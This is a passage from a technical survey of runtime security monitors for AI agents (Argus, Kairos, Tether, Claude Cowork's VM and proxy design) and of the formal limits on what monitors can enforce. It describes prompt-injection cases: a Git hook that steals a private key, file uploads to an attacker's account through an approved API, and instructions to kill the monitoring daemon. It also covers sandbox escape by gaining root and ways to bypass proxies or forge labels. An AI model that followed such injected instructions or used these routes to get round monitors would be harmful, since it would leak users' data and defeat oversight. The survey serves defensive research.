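Argus reduced the average attack success rate from 54.5% to 25.9%. The paper's headline figure is a 74.1% defence success rate, but this includes attacks that the models ignored without help from Argus. Argus worked best against attacks that ran unusual commands or sent credentials away. Attacks through files, search results and web pages were harder to stop because they use the same operations as ordinary work. With every model except Opus, 53% to 80% of those attacks still succeeded.

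No attack shut Argus down, although some scenarios told the agent to find the daemon and kill it. Task completion fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, not counting the time a paused program waits for the second language model.

Argus follows the descendants of a single agent process. If two agents run separately and exchange data through a message queue, it can't link one agent's read of a secret to the other agent's transmission.

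### Kairos

Some actions reveal their purpose only later. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a guide on the web tells the agent to install a Git hook, a script that Git runs at every commit. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work, but this one might be an attacker's. Kairos postpones the decision:

1. The agent writes the script. The written policy can't approve this because the content came from an untrusted page, so Kairos keeps the change in a temporary layer over the user's files.
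2. The agent continues as if the change were permanent. It makes a commit, and Git runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and the policy refuses.
4. With this evidence, a language model or a person decides to discard the script. The user's real folder has never contained it.

Kairos can also delay network requests that would change something on another computer, giving the agent a placeholder reply in the meantime. If the agent is fetching information, it needs the real reply to continue, so Kairos has to decide at once whether to allow the request.

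The policy releases an action immediately if the values that control it, such as a web address, came from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. Kairos identifies those values by matching text. If the agent rewords a trusted value, Kairos only sends the action for a decision, but it may not recognise a secret that the agent has encoded.

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. A stricter version that refused every uncertain action was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. When an attacker could rewrite the injected text over several rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

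Delaying actions can also keep an agent from finishing its work. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, an agent under attack completed 37.1% of its work with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Later steps sometimes depended on an action that Kairos was still holding, and the drop was largest on tasks with two or more held actions.

These benchmarks simulate tools inside a program, so they did not test Kairos at its real boundary. Hempel and colleagues converted each simulated call into an event that included the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument contained the destination. In a real virtual machine, Kairos would instead receive file operations and web requests, with less information about their purpose. The results are good evidence for postponing decisions, but they don't show how well Kairos handles the semantic gap.

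The language model's decisions increased token use, the amount of text the models process, by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. In separate measurements on the real virtual machine, Kairos added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each web request.

### What each monitor has to trust

| Monitor | Where it gets its context | Components it trusts, besides itself |
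|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | Rules from an operator or an agent | The kernel and the rules loaded before the session |
| AgentBouncer | The task, tool call and stated reason, from the harness | The kernel, installed system programs, the harness and the model provider |
| Argus | The harness's requests to the model, compared with the user's input | The kernel and the user's input |
| Kairos | The user's task, the written policy and a record of earlier actions | The host computer, the virtual machine's isolation and the model provider |

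AgentBouncer depends most on the harness. A compromised harness could describe a malicious command as part of the user's task, and the language model would judge the command on that basis. Argus avoids this by comparing the task with input that the kernel recorded. However, some programs have their encryption built in, so Argus can't read their requests to the model and relies on the recorded input alone.

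In all three systems, a language model can make the wrong decision, but the systems differ in how much that decision can allow. Argus's second model approves one paused operation at a time, though its answer may be reused for an identical operation later in the session. In Kairos, the language model can release an action that the policy left undecided, but it can't override a refusal. AgentBouncer lets the language model approve a whole folder at once, which saves time but covers files that the model never checked. In one test, the model allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to the entire `/sys` folder, and a malicious tool later used that permission to read a kernel setting.

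## Claude Cowork: a network proxy moved inside the virtual machine

Kairos is a research system, but Anthropic has used a similar boundary in a commercial product, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads and changes files in a folder the user selects. In May 2026, Anthropic described how it had rearranged Cowork around a virtual machine, and how files had leaked through a network proxy that was working as designed. To fix this, Anthropic added another proxy inside the virtual machine, close to the code it has to control.

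### From the virtual machine to the host

Most users of Claude Code are developers who can read a shell command before approving it. Anthropic didn't expect this of Cowork's users, so it wanted limits that didn't depend on users' approval. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine (the guest) on the user's computer (the host). The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and isolates them from the host, came with the user's operating system.

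The guest had its own Linux kernel and files. It also received the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, a security practitioner's look at the Mac version in early 2026, found the Claude Code program installed in the guest and a separate Linux account for each session. Injected text could still make the agent damage the selected folder, but no outside process could exempt a command from the sandbox.

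With this design, the agent couldn't answer the user if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file and web tools now keep working when the virtual machine is down, while shell commands return "workspace unavailable".

Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. This is fair for shell commands and scripts, which are the hardest actions to check in any other way. But the built-in file and web tools now run on the host, where the desktop app checks their requests. A mistake in those checks, such as mishandling symbolic links, could expose any file the user's account can open.

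Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. It found them harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some couldn't run there at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine's limits don't apply to these servers, so a malicious one could read files outside the selected folder.

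Other actions also bypass the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's security documentation for Claude for Government, a version that still uses a local virtual machine, the list of approved addresses doesn't cover web searches or connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Pluto Security, which examined Cowork in detail, considers browser control the riskiest feature because it uses the user's own Chrome browser and any accounts the user is logged in to.

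### A leak through an approved address

In the first design, a proxy checked the destination of the guest's network traffic against a list of approved addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to reach its models and file storage, because Cowork couldn't run without it.

A malicious document in the user's folder could exploit this by instructing Claude to upload other files to Anthropic's storage under the attacker's account. The proxy would allow the upload because Anthropic's address is on the list. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the security company PromptArmor documented the problem two days after Cowork's preview release. The underlying weakness in Claude's code execution environment was known before Cowork existed.

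This is a semantic gap. The policy was meant to keep the user's files away from strangers, but the proxy checked only the address, and the user and the attacker were both customers of the service at that address. Anthropic had treated the list of allowed addresses as a set of safe destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function available there.

### Why the repair is inside the guest

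The new proxy decrypts traffic from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API. It passes a request only if it carries the session token that Cowork issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an upload that uses the attacker's key. If injected text makes Claude upload a file with the correct token, the file goes to the user's own account, where the attacker can't normally collect it. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

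Anthropic's servers couldn't easily make the same check. A request with the attacker's key looks like an ordinary request from a paying customer, and nothing in it shows that it came from someone else's Cowork session. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because "only the VM knows provenance", meaning where the request came from.

This explains why the check can't run on Anthropic's servers, but it doesn't rule out running it on the host. A proxy there could also identify traffic from the guest, decrypt it and compare the token with the one Cowork issued. Code in the guest would find that proxy harder to attack, but the host would have to handle decrypted traffic from an untrusted machine.

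Independent accounts differ from Anthropic's on where the proxy runs. Pluto Security reverse-engineered the Mac version in March 2026 and placed the decrypting proxy on the host. But the certificates it found named coworkd, the main service inside the guest, so the proxy probably runs there, as Anthropic says. Such disagreements are a reason for companies to document their sandboxes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that sandboxing products rarely have thorough documentation and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

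Pluto Security also found that the proxy decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's API. Connections to other approved sites, such as GitHub and the package registries, stayed encrypted, as they do in Claude Code's proxy. If an attacker can receive uploads through one of those sites, the token check won't help, because those sites don't use Cowork's tokens. An operator has to remove such sites from the approved list or find another way to check which account a request uses.

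### What survives if an attacker controls the guest

The new proxy runs outside the agent's process but inside the guest's operating system. It is better protected than a plugin in the harness. Normally, code that the agent runs uses an unprivileged Linux account, so it can't change the memory of a service that runs as root, the account with full control of the system. If that code gains root, however, it can probably disable or bypass the token check.

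Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. Two act outside the guest's kernel and should keep working even if an attacker gains root in the guest. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic kept them minimal because it relied on the outer layers.

An attacker with root in the sandbox may or may not be able to get around the list of approved addresses. Pluto Security found that in March 2026 a proxy on the host enforced the list. In that case the attacker could reach only approved addresses, but could use their own account at Anthropic's API, as in the original leak. Anthropic's *Network proxy*, which covers a version of the desktop app for companies that use their own model provider, instead describes the list as being inside the sandbox, where root might be able to remove it. Because "a proxy setting is routing, not enforcement," Anthropic tells companies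 that need a guarantee to block direct connections at their own firewall.

The limit to the selected folder failed in a test by the security company Accomplish AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the company's researchers used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root in the guest, and could then read and change files across the host Mac. The guest could access the host's whole file system and relied on its own permissions to keep ordinary sessions out of it.

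| Protection | Where it acts | If an attacker gains root in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel and memory | Hypervisor | Holds unless the hypervisor has a flaw |
| Credentials in the keychain | Host | Stay outside the guest, but its session token may be exposed |
| Limit to the selected folder | Guest, in the version Accomplish AI tested | Fails |
| List of approved addresses | Host or guest, depending on the version | Holds on the host, may fail in the guest |
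| Session-token check | Proxy in the guest | Probably fails |
| Separate accounts for sessions | Guest | Fails |

Accomplish AI published its findings in July 2026 and estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without fixing the issue directly, but the next version ran Cowork in the cloud by default, which avoids this route. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, describes the issue as partially mitigated. People who still run Cowork locally would be better protected if the host shared only the selected folders, because root in the guest couldn't change that limit.

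### Did the custom part fail?

Anthropic concludes that custom components deserve the most suspicion. Its hypervisors and established sandboxing tools held up, but the proxy it built to enforce the list of addresses let files out. A new proxy hasn't had the years of testing that attackers and researchers have given widely used tools.

The leak only partly supports this lesson. The proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad, so an older, well-tested proxy with the same list would have allowed the same upload. Pluto Security found that the repaired version uses an existing open-source library to intercept traffic, but the new protection comes from Anthropic's rule about session tokens, which no general-purpose proxy could have included.

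The attack on the Mac version began with a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is among the most widely tested software, and became serious because of how Cowork shared the host's files. It did not require the hypervisor to fail. Established components are still a sensible choice, but their track record doesn't show that a product has connected them safely.

### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches employees' computers for suspicious programs. The software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running but can't inspect the processes inside it, so it might miss a stolen file or a malicious script there that it would flag on the host.

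A company can't simply install its own monitor in the virtual machine. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* describes an attempt to add an eBPF monitoring program to the guest. Cowork detected the changed disk image and rebuilt the virtual machine. This check makes it harder for an attacker to hide in the guest permanently, but it also blocks changes by the company's security team.

The same blind spot could help an attacker who is already on the host. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes research by Armadin showing that, on the Windows version, a program already running on the computer could gain root in the guest and lift its network restrictions. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That is reasonable if the guest's purpose is to protect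 the host from the agent, since such a program can already use the user's account. But the attacker could then work inside the guest, where security software on the host can't monitor them.

Moving the agent loop to the host probably restored some visibility, because file tools and local MCP servers now run as ordinary processes there. For activity in the guest, Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, which help with investigations but can't stop an action in progress. In Claude for Government, the logs normally include each tool's name, outcome and approval status, and Anthropic provides no built-in step that inspects content before it leaves.

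Cowork also keeps detailed records on the user's computer. In March 2026, Pluto Security found that these included complete tool calls and the model's reasoning, and that some remained after the user deleted the session. Any program on the computer could read them, so an attacker could get sensitive material from records meant to help investigators. In June, Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve central records of Claude's use, did not cover Cowork, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* now states that it does.

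### Sessions in the cloud

In October 2026, Cowork began running new sessions in the cloud by default for more of its users. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, quoted in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), explained that users disliked how a local virtual machine used disk space and battery power and reduced performance, and that their work stopped when they closed the laptop. Local sessions remain available in some existing installations, but users of the new combined chat and Cowork product can't choose to run tasks locally, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

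| Component | First local design | Later local design | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Guest | Host | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and scripts | Guest | Guest | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Access to the user's local files | Folder mounted in the guest | Mounted folder for code, desktop app for file tools | Desktop app on the user's computer |
| Local MCP servers | Guest, where possible | Host | Host, through the desktop app |

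The cloud version also moves network enforcement outside the sandbox, to a proxy that all traffic must pass through. According to Anthropic, code inside the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass this proxy, which allows traffic only to approved destinations. That limit should hold even if an attacker has root in the sandbox, but a list of approved destinations alone wouldn't have prevented the original leak. Enterprise customers avoid this problem by default because their cloud sessions have no general network access unless the setting is changed.

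Login tokens for connected services never enter the cloud sandbox. Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services, much as a tool gateway does. The sandbox does hold session tokens, but they expire within hours.

A cloud session requests local files through the desktop app, which checks each request against the user's permissions and connected folders. Root access in the cloud sandbox therefore doesn't give an attacker direct access to the user's disk, unlike root access in the test on the Mac. The desktop app's check now has to be correct for every request, and any file it releases goes to Anthropic's servers. A company's EDR software still can't inspect the sandbox, which no longer runs on a computer the company controls.

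## One policy enforced at four places: a worked comparison

The example rule is that once an agent has read a secret file, it may send nothing outside the organisation. An operator could enforce it in the harness, at a tool gateway, in the kernel or at a network proxy. A short invented session shows how much of the rule each can enforce.

### The run

A user asks an agent to email a summary of `payroll.csv`, which is a secret file, to Dana in finance, and then to run a project's tests. The agent does the following:

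1. It reads `payroll.csv` with the harness's built-in file tool.
2. The model writes a short summary.
3. The agent calls `send_email`, an MCP tool behind the company's gateway. It has picked the wrong Dana from the address book, and this one works for a supplier.
4. The agent runs `python run_tests.py`. The script connects to an outside server and uploads a test report.

The rule forbids the email and the upload. Read literally, it also forbids step 2 if an outside company hosts the model, because the harness has to send the file's contents to that company. An operator would have to exempt the model provider, host the model internally or keep secret files away from the agent. This example assumes the provider is exempt.

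Suppose only one monitor is running and nothing else passes it information. The gateway is inside the company. All traffic from the agent's machine leaves through the proxy, which checks destinations but doesn't decrypt anything.

| Placement | What reaches it | What it can decide | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness middleware | The file read, the email's recipient and text, the command that starts the script | Block the email because of the earlier read, and allow or refuse the whole test command | The upload, if it allows the command |
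| Tool gateway | The email's recipient and text | Allow or refuse outside email in every session | The file read and the script |
| Kernel monitor | The file read, the script's start, and the address of every connection | Block the upload because of the earlier read | The email's recipient |
| Network proxy | The destination of every connection | Allow or refuse each server in every session | The file read and the email's recipient |

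The middleware receives both the read and the recipient, so it can stop this email and still allow outside email in sessions that involve no secrets. It could stop the upload only by refusing the test command, which would leave the user without test results.

A kernel monitor that tracks labels, such as ActPlane, can stop the upload without stopping the tests. It labels the harness when the harness opens `payroll.csv`, and the script inherits the label. But the email leaves the machine over an encrypted connection to the gateway, as an email to a colleague would. If the monitor blocked that connection, the agent would lose every tool behind the gateway.

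The gateway and the proxy have no record of the read, so they can only apply the same rule to every session. If the proxy decrypted the traffic, it could search the email's text for entries from the payroll file, but a summary of the file might not repeat any of them.

The monitor's definition of a read also affects the result. *Tether*, which traces the system calls of shell commands, treats a command as having read every file it opens. When an agent searched a whole disk for some text, the search opened the secret files too, and Tether blocked the agent's later actions even if no secret text had reached the agent. Middleware would have received only the search command and its output, so it would have avoided this false alarm, but it could miss a secret file that the command printed.

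### The visibility condition

The gaps in the table occur because a monitor's verdict depends only on the information about a run that has reached it at its placement, including earlier events it has stored. If a permitted run and a forbidden run give the monitor the same information up to and including the action awaiting a decision, it must allow both or block both.

Here is such a pair for the gateway:

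```
Run A:  read price-list.csv  ->  email supplier "Costs rose 4%"
Run B:  read payroll.csv     ->  email supplier "Costs rose 4%"

At the gateway:  f(A) = f(B) = email supplier "Costs rose 4%"
```

The price list isn't secret, so the rule permits run A and forbids run B, but the gateway receives the same call in both. Closer analysis of the text wouldn't help, because an agent that has read no secrets may send any message, including one identical to a forbidden email. A gateway that must catch every violation therefore has to refuse all outside email.

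*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a design for passing signed security information between agent controls, states a similar result. If one component drops a field that a later decision depends on, the later component must refuse the request or risk accepting an invalid one.

Making the monitor random doesn't solve the problem either. If the gateway blocks the message above with probability q, it blocks both run A and run B with probability q. To catch 99% of such violations, it would have to refuse 99% of the permitted emails that look the same.

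Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a more general version for monitors that make errors. For any tolerated rate of missed violations, the information available to the monitor sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions. No rule or combination of classifiers that uses the same information can do better. Extra information can lower this minimum but never raise it.

Ray's result assumes that blocking an action doesn't change the information the monitor receives. Agents often respond to a refusal by trying something else, so error rates measured on recorded sessions may not hold once the monitor starts blocking.

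A monitor can in principle reach a correct verdict if no permitted run looks the same to it as a forbidden one, but it must also be able to act on that verdict. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. The harness can only observe a web search that runs on the model provider's servers.

### Delay over 100 calls

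Suppose the agent makes 100 tool calls, one per model turn. According to Microsoft, a policy check in the agent's own process takes under 0.1 milliseconds and a network round trip takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. A gate on the same machine takes about 1 millisecond, based on SoundGate's measurements. ActPlane puts one model turn at 2 to 10 seconds.

| Source of delay | Per call | 100 calls | Compared with the fastest model time (200 s) |
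|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the harness's process | Under 0.1 ms | Under 0.01 s | Under 0.005% |
| Gate on the same machine | About 1 ms | About 0.1 s | About 0.05% |
| Gate across a network | 1 to 10 ms | 0.1 to 1 s | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Model turns | 2 to 10 s | 200 to 1,000 s | |

Moving the check from the harness to a distant gateway therefore adds at most about a second to a session that lasts more than three minutes. Few users would notice the delay even if the model requested five calls per turn, in which case the fastest session would take 40 seconds and a second would be 2.5% of that.

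Erlingsson and Schneider's 1999 performance argument is therefore weak for tool calls. They were inserting checks before individual machine instructions, and overhead still matters when events are that frequent. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 6.92 microseconds with 32 of its rules loaded. A build that opens 100,000 files would take about 0.6 seconds longer. If each opening instead had to wait 1 millisecond for a separate gate, the build would take 100 seconds longer, and a 10-millisecond network trip for each would add almost 17 minutes. A system-call monitor therefore has to decide most calls in the kernel or somewhere almost as close.

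Their other argument, that a separate monitor limits which events a policy can refer to, still holds for tool calls. The gateway could not distinguish run A from run B even if it answered instantly.

These figures are for fixed rules. With such rules, most of an outside monitor's delay comes from reaching it. SoundGate takes about 290 nanoseconds to decide but about 53 microseconds to answer a client over a local connection. With a human or model judge, most of the delay comes from the decision itself. If a language model took 2 seconds to review each call, 100 reviews would add 200 seconds wherever the monitor ran. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each call, five approvals would add 150 seconds. Putting the judge in the harness would save at most a second of network time, so sending the judge fewer calls would save more.

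### Two monitors with separate histories

In the payroll run, middleware could stop the email and a kernel monitor could stop the upload, so it makes sense to run both. Schneider and colleagues show that if two monitors can only halt a run, and one enforces policy P while the other enforces policy Q, together they enforce "P and Q".

This works because a run continues only while both monitors allow it. If one monitor halts the run early, that can't break the other monitor's policy, because both policies are safety properties and a run that satisfies a safety property still satisfies it when cut short.

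But P and Q may add up to less than the organisation wanted. Suppose a script reads `payroll.csv` and prints the total, and the agent then emails the total to the supplier:

- The kernel monitor records the read. It allows the connection to the gateway because the email might be going to a colleague.
- The middleware receives a shell command, some output and then an outside email. It allows the email because it has no record of a secret read.

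Each monitor has enforced its own policy correctly, and the payroll total has still left the company. The kernel monitor knew about the read and the middleware knew about the recipient, but neither had both facts. If f1(t) and f2(t) are what reaches each monitor, the difference is this:

```
Two separate monitors:  allow t if D1(f1(t)) and D2(f2(t)) both allow it
One joint monitor:      allow t if D(f1(t), f2(t)) allows it
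```

A joint monitor can base one decision on both facts. *guardscope* (2026), a survey of runtime controls for agents, describes one way to collect them. A tool called AgentSight records traffic to the model and kernel events and matches the two records, but it only observes.

*Tether* combines information from system calls and a network proxy, and it also blocks actions that violate the policy. It runs each shell command in a temporary layer over the real files and holds the command's network requests in the proxy. The system calls show which files the command read, but only the IP address of the server it contacted. The proxy supplies the server's name and the contents of the request. Tether checks both the name and the IP address, so a program can't hide the real destination behind a false name. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether saves the file changes and forwards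 the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

In replayed sessions from two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 89.2% of the attacks when it had the same policy, and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless sessions. It missed attacks inside scripts because it judged only the commands.

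The comparison favours Tether in two ways. The researchers counted only sessions in which Tether could trace every action, which excluded sessions with background programs or database queries. They had also used benchmark sessions to refine the policy. In the tests, Tether decrypted web traffic only to simulated servers. To decrypt traffic to real servers, it would need a general-purpose decrypting proxy.

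### Monitors that rewrite or refuse calls

Schneider and colleagues' result covers monitors that end the run. Agent monitors more often refuse one call and let the agent continue, and some rewrite calls, as Microsoft's "transform" verdict allows. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker show in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors* that running two such monitors side by side doesn't always enforce both policies. In one of their examples, a file monitor closes files that a program has left open. A logging monitor running alongside it is supposed to record every action, but it misses these closures because the program didn't request them.

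The email rule could fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent addresses the summary to a mailing list called `finance-review`, and the middleware approves it because the list belongs to the company. A later component replaces the list with its members' addresses, one of which belongs to an outside accountant, so the mail server sends the summary to an address the middleware never checked.

Bauer and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is an automatic check that rejects a pair of monitors if one can suppress or insert actions that the other regulates. The second is to run the monitors in a fixed order, so that the later monitor works on the earlier one's output. For the mailing list, this means checking recipients after the last component that can change them.

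If the check has to come earlier, the final component needs evidence that the later change was legitimate. Zheng and Yang give the example of a payment addressed to a merchant's nickname, which an adapter later replaces with a bank account. The adapter's signature doesn't prove that it chose the right account, so their design also requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the nickname to the account. This prevents a compromised adapter from substituting another account, provided the directory's entry is correct.

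Refusals can also leave two monitors with different histories. Suppose the middleware allows the agent to read `payroll.csv` and records a secret read, but the kernel then refuses to open the file. The middleware will block all outside email for the rest of the session, even though the agent learned nothing from the file. Recording the read only after the tool reports success could cause the opposite error. If a tool reads the file and passes part of it on before timing out, the middleware might never record the read.

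*Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) deals with the first error by having each policy make a suggestion and update its history only if the system follows that suggestion. *Tether* includes a computer-checked proof of a related property, that a refused action leaves its labels unchanged. Updating the history this way is fairly easy when one program makes the final decision. A harness and a gateway on different machines would have to report outcomes to each other and decide what to record when a report doesn't arrive.

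### Passing a label to the gateway

The gateway doesn't need the whole session to tell run A from run B. It needs one fact, which the harness can attach to each call as a label. If g(t) is the call together with its label, the two runs now differ:

```
g(A) = (email supplier "Costs rose 4%", "no secret read")
g(B) = (email supplier "Costs rose 4%", "secret read")
```

The gateway can now block run B and allow run A without seeing the conversation or the contents of the payroll file. It should treat a missing label as "secret read". Otherwise, the rule wouldn't apply to an outdated harness that never sends labels.

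A signature can protect the label in transit. In Zheng and Yang's prototype, verifying all the signed information for an action took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole process took 7.17 milliseconds. That is roughly as long as a network trip, and it adds up to about 0.7 seconds over 100 calls.

Zheng and Yang also tested what happens when controls pass on too little information. They simulated 2,560 attacks in which, for example, a component dropped a label or changed a destination after approval. The full design prevented every harmful effect, while the best of the incomplete combinations allowed a harmful effect in 65.6% of the attacks. The researchers generated the attacks from 32 kinds of fault they had defined themselves, and they used no live model. The results are good evidence that the checks depend on one another, but they don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

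### False labels

If a malicious package takes over the harness, it can attach "no secret read" to every call. Then g(A) and g(B) are the same again, so the gateway must treat both runs alike. Signing the label doesn't help, because a signature shows which component produced the label, not whether it is true. Zheng and Yang accept this limit. If an attacker obtains a key that the system trusts to start a chain, every guarantee that rests on that key fails. They also rely on the agent's runtime to ensure that the signed record covers everything the model received.

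As with Microsoft's ACS, an honest harness can also attach a false label if a script reads the file.

The gateway could instead keep the record itself, as AgentCore does for its temporal policies. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes an MCP layer that does this for untrusted content. The layer gives agents only identifiers for its records, and before a critical call it checks those records rather than a label supplied by the agent. The same method could track secret files, but like AgentCore's it would miss any read that doesn't go through the gateway, such as one by the built-in file tool.

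It also matters whether the label belongs to the session or to the data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a system that checks labels when one tool passes another a reference to stored data. If the agent reads the plain text and copies it into an ordinary argument, the label is lost. A stricter setting returns only a reference when the agent reads classified data. This prevents such copying unless the agent can get the text some other way, but it also prevents the model from summarising text it hasn't received. A label on the whole session remains however the agent rewords the text, but it blocks unrelated messages as well.

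The kernel monitor could also supply the label. It recorded the opening of `payroll.csv` whether the built-in tool or a script opened it, and a compromised harness can't erase that record without also compromising the kernel. A trusted component outside the harness could then mark connections from labelled processes before they reach the gateway. But if one harness process serves several users, reading a secret in one session would label the whole process, and the gateway would refuse everyone's outside email. The operator could avoid this by giving each session its own process.

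Without such a link, a compromised harness can still send the payroll summary through the gateway under a false label. It can't connect to the supplier directly, because the kernel monitor blocks that without relying on the harness. The gateway can also limit the damage with rules that don't depend on history, such as a list of approved outside recipients.
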